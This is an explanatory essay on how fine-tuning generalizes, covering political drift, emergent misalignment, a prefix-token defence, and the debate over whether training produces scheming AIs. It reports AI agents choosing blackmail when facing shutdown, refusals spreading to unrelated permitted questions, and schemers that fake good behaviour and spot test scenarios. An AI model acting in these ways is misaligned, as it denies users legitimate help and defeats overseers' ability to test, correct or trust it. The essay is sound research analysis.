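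Some of the answers were extreme. On 85 prompts that probed for hard-right views, the right-leaning model's average extremity score rose from 0.09 before fine-tuning to 0.28 after. On another 85 that probed for hard-left views, its score rose from 0.11 to 0.31. A shift to the right alone doesn't obviously explain the second increase, so fine-tuning may also have weakened a general reluctance to take extreme positions. Graham and colleagues report in their conference poster that one model gave extreme answers to a very benign prompt 28% of the time.

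The size of the effect varied between models and tests. Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open-weight model, moved only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. On an external set of opinion-survey questions, GPT-4.1's partisan score moved from +0.05 to +0.01 after right-leaning training and to +0.07 after left-leaning training. Both shifts were in the expected direction but small.

### How the effect fades with distance

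*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026), a workshop study, fine-tuned models on liberal or conservative conversations, then tested them on direct political questions, broader questions about worldview, and a task that measures gender bias. The ideological shifts weakened as questions became less related in meaning to the training data, but they still influenced the models' behavior on the gender-bias task.

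This is compatible with the economics experiments. Graham and colleagues measured the largest shifts on ideological subjects and smaller ones on everyday subjects such as food choices and vacation planning. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. Because answers on criminal justice shifted, the models had not learned a rule strictly limited to economics, and the control results show that they had not changed indiscriminately either.

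It is hard to know in advance which subjects are close to the training data. Graham and colleagues asked their economics models to choose between literal directions, such as left or right at a fork, clockwise or counterclockwise when stirring, and port or starboard. The original model picked the right-coded option 47% of the time, compared with 54% after right-leaning economics training and 42% after left-leaning training. Choices between east and west stayed at 50%, which suggests that the shift came from associations between words.

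The tone of the training data can also change a model's behavior on other topics. Another experiment fine-tuned a model on accurate answers about food safety, rewritten in the voice of a wellness magazine. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's credulity rose by 0.48 on health questions, by 0.38 on history questions, and even by 0.27 on the control questions. A model trained on the same information in a plain scientific voice became less credulous, so the facts about food can't explain the increase.

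The workshop study also trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, gig work and medical overdiagnosis. These documents changed the models' sentiment on directly related questions but had no effect on tangential questions or downstream tasks. The study concludes that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than beliefs implanted as facts.

### Training for better behavior

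If a narrow dataset can make a model behave worse in general, a suitable one might make it behave better. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this on Anthropic's older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by acting unethically. In one, an AI agent about to be shut down discovers an engineer's affair and could use it for blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three such tests.

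Training directly on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas, all showing an assistant that did not take the unethical option, reduced the rate only to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned actively about its values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these, about 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

A very different dataset matched that result with only 3 million tokens. In it, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, and the assistant answers carefully. The assistant has no decision of its own to make and no tools to use, yet the training carried over to tests in which the model had to act by itself.

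The difference was clearer on separate audits for many kinds of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like the tests did not reduce misalignment there, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider training on test-like cases risky, because it can make misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. They report a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included synthetic dilemmas. It almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

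Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. Part of their evidence comes from skipping the last step in making the dataset, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. After training on the dataset without this step, the misbehavior rate was still 19%. Asking for advice about dilemmas was therefore not enough, and most of the improvement came from the quality of the answers.

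They also propose an explanation for the original failures. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, while the tests required the model to use tools. They hypothesize that when safety training covers a situation poorly, the model returns to its "pretraining prior", the expectations it learned from pretraining text. It would then treat the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and act as an AI in such a story might. The behavior would carry over from pretraining, since it depends closely on the plot.

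Two results support that explanation. First, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the safety training depended partly on the name. Second, training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehavior, even though none of the stories were aimed specifically at blackmail. In the most successful experiment, training on a mix of these stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

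The documents about factory farming and gig work did not have such broad effects, although both projects trained on synthetic text. One likely reason is that Anthropic's documents described how an AI like the model behaves, while the others described the outside world. A new belief about what assistants are like could affect how the model handles every request, whereas one about farming need not affect unrelated requests.

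Good results on one set of dilemmas do not show that alignment training usually generalizes this well. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have frequently affected it only in narrow contexts.

### Why a change of character might be the simpler rule

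One explanation for the broad effects is that simplicity depends on what a model has already learned. A description of right-leaning views on crime, parenting and the environment would be very long if it started from nothing. But a pretrained model was trained on text by many people who hold such views, so it may need only a small adjustment to write like one of them. Limiting the new views to economics would require that adjustment plus a condition for when to apply it.

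Suppose the condition takes 10 extra bits to describe. As with the two mango rules, the odds then favor the broad rule by 1,024 to 1, however many economics answers the model is trained on. But if the broad rule makes a parenting answer in the model's original style half as likely as the restricted rule does, each such answer adds one bit of evidence for the restricted rule, and ten of them make the odds even. An answer about formatting a spreadsheet adds nothing, because both rules predict it equally well.

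*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) is consistent with this explanation. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Fine-tuning on insecure code could make a less trustworthy character more probable, whereas code written for a security class gives no reason to expect such a character.

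The economics experiments provide some support. Graham and colleagues put five of the fine-tuning examples in the original GPT-4.1's prompt. This reproduced most of the shift that fine-tuning caused on economics questions. On other subjects, the model's answers usually shifted in the same direction as with fine-tuning, but much less. The model must therefore have associated economic views with views on other subjects before any fine-tuning.

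The details also fit the idea that the model adopts a particular character better than the idea that it shifts along a single left-right scale. After training on answers that praised classical music in the voice of a snobbish professor, GPT-4.1 moved right on some subjects and left on others, including the environment. Graham and colleagues think the model had adopted the character of the professor, whose views aren't consistently left or right. They say the mechanism remains unknown.

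Soligo and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence, which Graham and colleagues summarize. A broad change of persona was an easier solution for the model than misbehavior confined to one subject. This is closer to the evidence the simplicity account needs, because it compares the two solutions independently of which one ordinary training produces.

Earlier training can also change which rule a model learns from fine-tuning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, added a stage between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning that trained models on synthetic documents discussing the principles they should follow. Two models given identical alignment fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which principles their documents discussed. A measure of simplicity that ignores earlier training could not have predicted this difference.

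Other results are harder to explain this way. Training on transcripts of well-behaved assistants did not improve results on the separate audits, even though the transcripts were compatible with a generally ethical character. If a general change were always simpler than a restricted one, those results should have improved. The transcripts without added reasoning may have been too similar to what Claude already wrote to change much, but that does not explain why the more effective test-like data also failed to carry over to the audits.

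The gradual fading is another difficulty, because if a broad rule and a restricted rule compete, one should usually dominate, but the measured shifts mostly lie in between. According to Graham and colleagues, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) attribute emergent misalignment to superposition, which means that a network stores features in overlapping directions. Strengthening one feature then partly strengthens its neighbors. This overlap would produce effects that fade with distance, and it could explain why fine-tuning on right-leaning economics slightly increased a model's preference for starboard.

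*Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, also proposes a geometric explanation. They point out that emergent misalignment, among other effects, contradicts the expectation that a model with so many parameters would absorb a few examples without changing elsewhere, especially when its parameters move only slightly.

### Tokens that appear in every prompt

*The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the change to the template that chat software wraps around each user's question. The part before the question, which the paper calls the prefix, often includes a standard instruction about the assistant's role. The same prefix precedes every fine-tuning example, so a model can lower its loss by attaching the new behavior to the prefix. Because the prefix also precedes every unrelated question, the new behavior can appear there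 too.

Fine-tuning several open-weight models on incorrect financial advice made their answers to general questions misaligned. On these questions, the fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B scored 39.7 from a judge that rated alignment from 0 to 100. Replacing ten tokens of the prefix with similar ones, such as the same word with different capitalization, raised its average score to 73.2. Making the same kind of change to the user's question instead gave a score of 36.7.

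A second experiment tested the cause more directly. In a transformer, each token produces vectors called keys and values, which later tokens use to gather information from it. Zhao and colleagues replaced the prefix's keys and values with those from the model before fine-tuning and left the rest of the fine-tuned model unchanged. Qwen-2.5-7B's score rose to 86.5, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 40.8 to 90.4.

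For Llama, the replacement also raised the score on financial questions from 22.8 to 70.0. Much of its bad financial advice had therefore depended on the prefix too, even though the model could have used the subject of the question as a cue. Zhao and colleagues connect this to simplicity bias and shortcut learning. The prefix appears in every training example, so the model can use it without detecting whether the question is about money.

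The tokens after the question may also carry the misalignment. In Qwen3-8B, whose template has no standard instruction, restoring the prefix did nothing, but restoring the tokens after the question reversed much of the misalignment. When Zhao and colleagues removed the prefix from training, misalignment could still emerge, and the tokens after the question then seemed to carry it.

This account and the character account conflict less than they appear to. This one explains where a model stores the change but not what the change is, and Zhao and colleagues allow that the prefix may encode a persona. The security-class result shows why the content of the change matters. A model can associate a template with behavior learned from either version of the insecure-code data, but only the version without a benign purpose produced broad misalignment.

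But a behavior such as answering briefly can spread by attaching to a template, without much change of character. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer factual questions with a name or other short phrase. Its answers to general questions then averaged 17 words. Restoring the original prefix representations brought that average back to 253 words, while answers to the factual questions stayed at about two words.

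### Keeping the change where it belongs

Zhao and colleagues also used the finding to design a training method. They add a penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning loss,

L = L_SFT + λ × L_KV,

where L_SFT is the ordinary loss, L_KV measures how far the keys and values of chosen tokens have moved relative to their original size, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalizing changes to the prefix makes it costly to attach the new behavior there, so the model has to rely more on the question.

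The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on incorrect legal advice. The aim is for the model to learn the bad behavior only on legal questions, so a successful method produces a low score on legal questions and keeps the score on general questions high.

| Training method | Alignment on general questions | Alignment on legal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.5 | 13.3 |
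| Mixing in well-behaved examples from other subjects | 64.1 | 15.3 |
| Penalty for changing outputs on such examples | 68.8 | 20.3 |
| Penalty on the prefix | 85.6 | 27.7 |
| Penalty on the user's question | 91.0 | 79.0 |

The penalty on the prefix gave the best balance. Llama could evidently learn something close to the restricted rule, but had not done so under ordinary fine-tuning. Penalizing changes to the question's tokens mostly prevented the model from learning the task.

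The same method helped with more ordinary goals. A model trained to refuse legal questions also refused 68% of unrelated ones, and the penalty on the prefix cut this to 20%. For a model trained to refuse financial questions, unrelated refusals fell from 91% to 47%. Both models still refused every question about the intended subject. The penalty limited the spread of refusals without eliminating it, and 47% is still a high rate for unrelated questions.

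Mixing in other data limits these wider changes better when the broad rule and the restricted one give different answers on the added examples. Graham and colleagues combined their economics answers with an equal amount of general assistant data. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed significantly from the original in all ten categories tested outside economics, while the right-leaning model differed significantly in only two. Many of the added questions probably had no political side, so they would have provided little evidence against a broad change in views.

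Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared four ways of limiting the spread during training. One penalized departures from a safe model's outputs, and another penalized departures from its internal features. A third preventively steered the model with an "evil" persona vector, and the fourth mixed in general instruction data. The best overall results came from choosing the mixed-in examples by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predicted them. In the parenting example, this means picking the answers that the broad rule predicts badly and leaving out the spreadsheets. Choosing examples this way requires a misaligned model for comparison, so someone must already have some idea of what the unwanted generalization looks like.

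## The dispute over predicting an AI's goals from a simplicity prior

Some researchers have tried to predict the goals of future, more capable AI systems by asking which goals a simplicity prior would favor. Their main concern is *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training because it plans to gain power later. A schemer could score well whatever its ultimate goal was, so its training scores wouldn't reveal that goal. The odds between rival goals would then depend on the prior, as they did with the two mango rules.

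### Counting possible goals

In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) discusses a counting argument for expecting that training will produce a schemer. An AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now would help it achieve most of them. On this argument, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so training should be more likely to produce one. Carlsmith prefers a looser version. He claims only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we learn that training avoids them. He admits that this isn't a very principled argument.

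Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, which have 19,999 possible sums. About 10^430,096,561 functions answer all 992 training problems correctly, and almost all of them do badly on the others. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would have had practically no chance of generalizing to new problems, yet it did.

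Some networks fit their training data but fail on everything else. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data. This produced parameter settings with near-perfect training accuracy that scored below 53% on new data, where chance is 50%. Many of these settings were close to the one that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5%. Training therefore avoids bad solutions even when many are nearby.

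Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favor any of them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside depends on how we choose the line. It is 1/3 if we join two random points on the circle, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line at right angles to it, and 1/4 if we pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. Similarly, the share of possible AIs that scheme depends on whether we count goals, programs or parameter settings.

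A commenter on that post objected that goals friendly to humans would be rare under almost any method of counting that didn't build them in. The post's author replied that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, but evolution has little difficulty producing legs because they are useful. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but gives that evidence less weight the less the counting method reflects how developers train AI.

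### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, who presented an influential version of the argument in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), objects to the addition example because he thinks we should count the programs or parameter settings that produce each function. Simple functions have many more of these.

Suppose that every program is 100 bits long. If a rule that draws a straight line through some data takes 20 bits, the other 80 can have any value, so 2^80 programs draw that line. If a table that memorizes each data point takes 70 bits, only 2^30 programs contain the table, however they behave on new data. Programs that draw the line are therefore 2^50 times as common, so counting programs predicts that learners will generalize. The Boolean-function experiments support a similar conclusion for real networks, since random parameters produced simple functions far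 more often than complex ones.

This defends the counting argument against the comparison with overfitting, but makes it depend on simplicity. Steven Byrnes, commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay, calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". The text "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness", but if random bits fill in the rest of the shorter text, the goal is very unlikely to be helpfulness.

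Another commenter asked what counting adds once simplicity supplies the probabilities, and pointed to CoinRun. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the agents' errors, although an astronomical number of strange rules would also have fit those levels. Byrnes answered that these agents were far too limited to scheme. A capable schemer would collect the moved coins too, whatever its long-term goal, so those levels wouldn't count against it.

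Carlsmith replied to the essay with an analogy. Bob ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican restaurants and one Indian restaurant. Without knowing his tastes, we would think he very likely ate Chinese food. We then learn that Bob once played golf in a city with 1,000 movie theaters and 100 golf courses. Counting venues would have misled us about his leisure activities, but that is little evidence about his taste in food.

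Likewise, the fact that networks generalize rather than overfit refutes the claim that training picks functions at random, but it doesn't show whether training favors schemers. Carlsmith accepts that good evidence about what training favors would quickly outweigh any counting argument. To show that scheming is improbable, Belrose and Pope also need to show that whatever prevents overfitting works against schemers. Their estimate that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less depends heavily on that step.

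### Hubinger's argument from simplicity

Hubinger treats an AI's complexity as a sum of three parts:

complexity = world model + planning method + goal.

He assumes that a schemer and an honest AI have the same world model and planning method and differ only in their goals. Training can give a schemer whatever long-term goal is simplest, whereas the honest AI needs the particular goal its designers intended, which may be complicated. If only simplicity matters, the schemer has the advantage.

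According to a distillation of the talk, deceptive models are simpler than genuinely aligned ones but slower, since they need more computation. A pure simplicity prior ignores running time. Hubinger has written that essentially all his hope for neural networks' biases comes from how they differ from a pure simplicity prior. He therefore disagrees with people who expect simplicity to make an AI safe, though he agrees that it helps networks generalize. The distillation also says that deliberately favoring faster models probably wouldn't work as a safety strategy, because they would be less competitive.

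Hubinger presents all this as tentative. In the talk, he says researchers understand the biases of machine learning poorly, so he analyzes two scenarios. In the first, different training runs can produce very different kinds of model, depending on what each run learns first. In the second, training reaches much the same kind of model by any path. The comparison of complexities is part of his analysis of the second scenario.

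Belrose and Pope reject the assumption that an AI has a separate goal that training could swap for another. They describe a hospital system that generates several plans for an operation, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the lowest-scoring one. We might call avoiding lawsuits its goal. But if it searched through enough plans, it would probably find one that exploits a quirk of the scoring, such as cleaning the operating room forever instead of operating. It wouldn't blackmail the hospital's managers into canceling surgery, because blackmail isn't one of the features that separate safe plans from risky ones in its training data.

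In their view, an AI learns many habits that depend on context, and its "goal" is our summary of them. Carlsmith objects that people do act on explicit goals. Someone who wants to go to New York, for example, buys a ticket because they have that goal and believe the ticket will help them get there. An AI that plans this way would have a goal in more than a loose sense, though it might not store that goal in a separate part of the network.

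### Which measure of simplicity applies

The purest simplicity prior is the *Solomonoff prior*, which gives weight to every possible program and halves that weight for each extra bit of length. Some theorists argue that this prior is malign. A very short program could simulate a simple universe where intelligent beings evolve, and those beings might realize that someone outside was using the program's output as a prediction. They could then give accurate predictions until a false one would benefit them.

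Others reply that, with enough data, a predictor based on the Solomonoff prior does as well as any computable method, so the beings would lose their influence if they kept giving false predictions. But nobody can calculate how much data is enough, and a limit on the total error doesn't rule out one very harmful mistake. Carlsmith gives such arguments little or no weight in predicting what training will produce.

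There is good reason not to apply them directly to neural networks. Solomonoff's method is impossible to run, and it compares programs of every length and running time. A network has a fixed number of parameters and does a fixed amount of computation at each step, though a language model can do more by writing out its reasoning before it answers. Hubinger says his argument doesn't depend on the Solomonoff prior. He says he used it because it is simple to reason about, and that he usually considers programs of limited size.

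But every program that a given network can run uses the same number of parameters, so description length needs another meaning. Carlsmith distinguishes three:

- The length of the program if someone rewrote the network's method in an ordinary programming language. This depends on the language.
- The number of parameters the network uses for the method. Using fewer leaves more for other tasks, which gives training a reason to prefer simple methods.
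- The prior probability itself, so that "simpler" just means "more probable". An argument that schemers are probable because they are simple would then be circular.

A different measure of simplicity, the local learning coefficient, comes from the theory of Bayesian learning in neural networks. It reflects how much the parameters can vary around a solution without much loss of accuracy. Solutions that allow more variation have lower coefficients and count as simpler. In well-behaved statistical models, the coefficient is half the number of parameters that affect the output, but in neural networks it can be lower.

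This measure doesn't always agree with program length. In one theoretical example, each symbol of a program normally contributes at most 1/2 to the coefficient, but at most 1/3 if the program still gives the right output after misreading that symbol once. A program that tolerates such errors can therefore count as simpler than an equally long one that doesn't. The coefficient also depends on the data, so using it to rank an AI's possible goals requires specifying the training data.

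Belrose and Pope think the known biases of neural networks make scheming less likely. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, but a schemer has to switch from helping people to betraying them when it notices a subtle sign that it could succeed. They also argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallow ones, which would make long chains of reasoning difficult.

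These reasons justify doubt, but not near certainty. The word "not" can reverse a language model's answer, so a general preference for smooth functions doesn't prevent large changes in response to small cues. A model that writes out its reasoning can also follow a longer chain of reasoning than it could in a single step.

### How many bits separate the goals

Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a model could save by having a simpler goal. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters. A goal that needed one parameter would save at most 999,999, or about a millionth of the model's capacity.

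The real saving would be much smaller, because a schemer needs to understand honesty to fake it. Both AIs therefore have the concept, and a simpler goal saves only on the parameters needed to turn an existing concept into a goal. Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, so a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any of them. If each bit takes one parameter, the simplest scheming goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one in 20 billion of the model's total. He concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but that the difference may be very small.

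Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on how simplicity affects training. If simple goals help only by freeing parameters for other uses, 50 parameters hardly matter. But if a goal's probability halves with each extra bit, 50 extra bits make it 2^50 (about 10^15) times less probable. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training works this way. The Boolean-function experiments found roughly this relationship, but for complete functions of seven inputs, not for goals within a large model.

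Under a simplicity prior, the number of goals of each kind matters as well as how simple each goal is. Suppose every goal takes 50 bits to specify, so that none is simpler than another. If a million goals would lead to scheming and only one is the intended goal, the scheming goals together are a million times as probable as the intended one. If scheming also requires 20 extra bits for planning and concealment, the two probabilities are about equal, because each extra bit halves the probability and 2^20 is roughly a million. Nobody has measured the number of scheming goals or the extra bits scheming requires, and a modest change in either can reverse the conclusion.

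Carlsmith also tests the argument by asking which goal it predicts. Suppose "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal for an AI with a detailed model of the world. A strong enough bias toward simple goals would then favor a hydrogen maximizer even if the AI had been trained only to collect gold coins. Carlsmith doubts that this would happen, and most stories about schemers give them goals related to their training. One could answer that training makes concepts such as gold coins easier to turn into goals, but it would do the same for the intended goal, which reduces the schemer's advantage.

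### Whether the rivals fit equally well

The simplicity argument assumes that the schemer and the honest AI do equally well in training. Byrnes explains that if an AI understands its situation, it will give the right answers because that is the best way to pursue almost any long-term goal.

Scheming takes extra work, however. The schemer has to reason about what its trainers want, whether to cooperate and how to avoid being caught, while the honest AI can go straight to the task. Carlsmith, replying to Belrose and Pope, wrote that he considers this extra reasoning more important than the simplicity of the schemer's goal. If scheming loses even 0.00001 bits per training example, ten million examples provide 100 bits of evidence against it, enough to outweigh a 50-bit advantage in simplicity. This calculation treats training as ideal Bayesian updating, and a very capable schemer might lose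 even less.

Some alignment researchers argue that an AI with the intended values often wouldn't get the lowest loss. If human raters reward agreeableness more than sincerity, a sincere AI will score worse than a flattering one. An AI with humanlike empathy might spend part of a math exercise wondering whether solving ten million calculus problems is a good use of its time, and so score worse than one that cares only about finishing them. In such cases, more data would push training toward the wrong values, even if the simplicity prior favored the right ones.

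The same researchers argue that simplicity bias helps an AI's abilities generalize more than its values. Almost any training task, even one with mistakes in it, rewards general skill. A capable AI can also correct its own errors. Suppose flawed data taught it that answers involving logarithms usually start with a 2. If its bridge design then failed a simulation, it could look for the mistake and stop relying on that rule.

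An AI that had learned to make people dependent on it would get no such correction from the world. It could notice the tendency, but whether it tried to change would depend on its current values. Outside the AI, only its designers would push those values toward the ones they intended.

One reply is that values may be easier to learn than effective action, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people care about. This text would give a model an accurate concept of human values, but the model might still not act on them. An AI could also learn to want its designers to correct it. The researchers accept this possibility but point out that training would first have to instill that desire reliably.

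The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues give some support to both sides. Training on ethical advice carried over to quite different situations, while training on test-like dilemmas didn't. The argument about loss therefore identifies a real risk, but doesn't show that good values will always generalize worse than skills.

### Predicting from the training data

Belrose and Pope also want to predict an AI's goals from its training data. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about a frog that snaps at flies. Small black dots in the frog's surroundings are usually flies, so the frog would get the same amount of food whether it aimed at flies or at black dots. Fodor thought the theory of natural selection couldn't explain why a frog would have one aim and not the other. Belrose and Pope answer that there may be no precise aim to explain, because evolution and training only need to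 produce good behavior in the situations a frog or an AI is likely to meet.

But those situations can change. In a room with black pellets, it matters whether the frog can tell them from flies. Belrose and Pope accept that predicting which learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations is a major open problem.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) argues that solving this problem is central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want. Most current alignment methods, including fine-tuning and learning from human preferences, work indirectly by changing the data a model learns from. The data shapes the model's internal structure, which determines how it behaves in new situations.

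Even data that specifies the right behavior perfectly may not be enough. Suppose the intended solution has the lowest possible loss, and a simpler solution has a slightly higher one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use a result from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that covers neural networks. After n examples, the log odds in favor of the simpler solution are approximately

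Δλ × log n − Δℓ × n,

where Δλ is the difference between the two local learning coefficients and Δℓ is the extra loss per example of the simpler solution. Its advantage grows with the logarithm of n, while the evidence against it grows in proportion to n. The intended solution therefore wins eventually, but possibly only after a very large number of examples.

Suppose Δλ is 100 and Δℓ is 0.01, using natural logarithms. The simpler solution is ahead until about 117,000 examples. Now suppose the two solutions differ on only one example in 100,000, where the simpler one has an extra loss of 5. Its average extra loss is 0.00005, and it stays ahead until about 35 million examples. A shortcut that fails only in rare situations can therefore persist through a lot of training, even when the data includes those situations.

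The formula describes Bayesian learning with many examples, and ordinary training may behave differently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to transformers that first approached a simple solution and later moved to a more complex and accurate one, as the theory predicts. But in that experiment the simple solution generalized and the later one relied on memorization, so a preference for simplicity can keep a model on the better rule, as with the watermarked digits.

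Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider an objection to their program: developers may be able to keep AI systems safe by trial and error, without a theory, since machine learning has advanced that way. They reply that engineers built early steam engines by tinkering, but needed thermodynamics to run them safely at extreme pressures and temperatures. The comparison makes a theory seem valuable, but it doesn't show that this one will be good enough.

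The second objection is that large networks may be too complicated to understand, so effort would be better spent on safeguards and policy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer that researchers have already found interpretable structure inside large language models. They concede that safety may require more understanding than researchers can achieve.

Reading the training examples one by one isn't enough to predict what a model will learn either. In an interview presented by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Owain Evans, who worked on the insecure-code experiments, explains that a model can combine harmless examples with what it knows from pretraining and infer a much broader character. The dry economics answers had this kind of effect. Predicting such effects requires knowing what the model already associates with the examples, so the prior still matters. For fine-tuning, that prior includes everything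 the model learned earlier.

### What the prior and the data each supply

Suppose a network is trained to detect tanks in photographs, and every picture with a tank was taken by day and every picture without one at night. From the training distribution, we can see that "there is a tank" and "it is daytime" both fit, and that the two rules disagree when a tank appears at night or an empty field by day, but we can't see which rule the network will learn. We could use a good prior to rank the rules, and might correctly predict that the network will detect daylight. But someone who knew only the prior, and had never seen the photographs, couldn't know that daylight was a possible answer.

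If the developers know where the rules give different answers, they can also change the result. They can add photographs of tanks at night to the training data, much as Langosco and colleagues added levels with moved coins, and the ranking of the rules then matters less.

Scheming is harder to handle this way. A schemer and an honest AI behave differently when there is a real opportunity to gain power and get away with it. Developers can imitate such opportunities, but a schemer that recognized the imitation would behave well, so the example would again fail to distinguish the two. The prior then matters a great deal, but researchers still disagree about how to measure it and whether it favors schemers.
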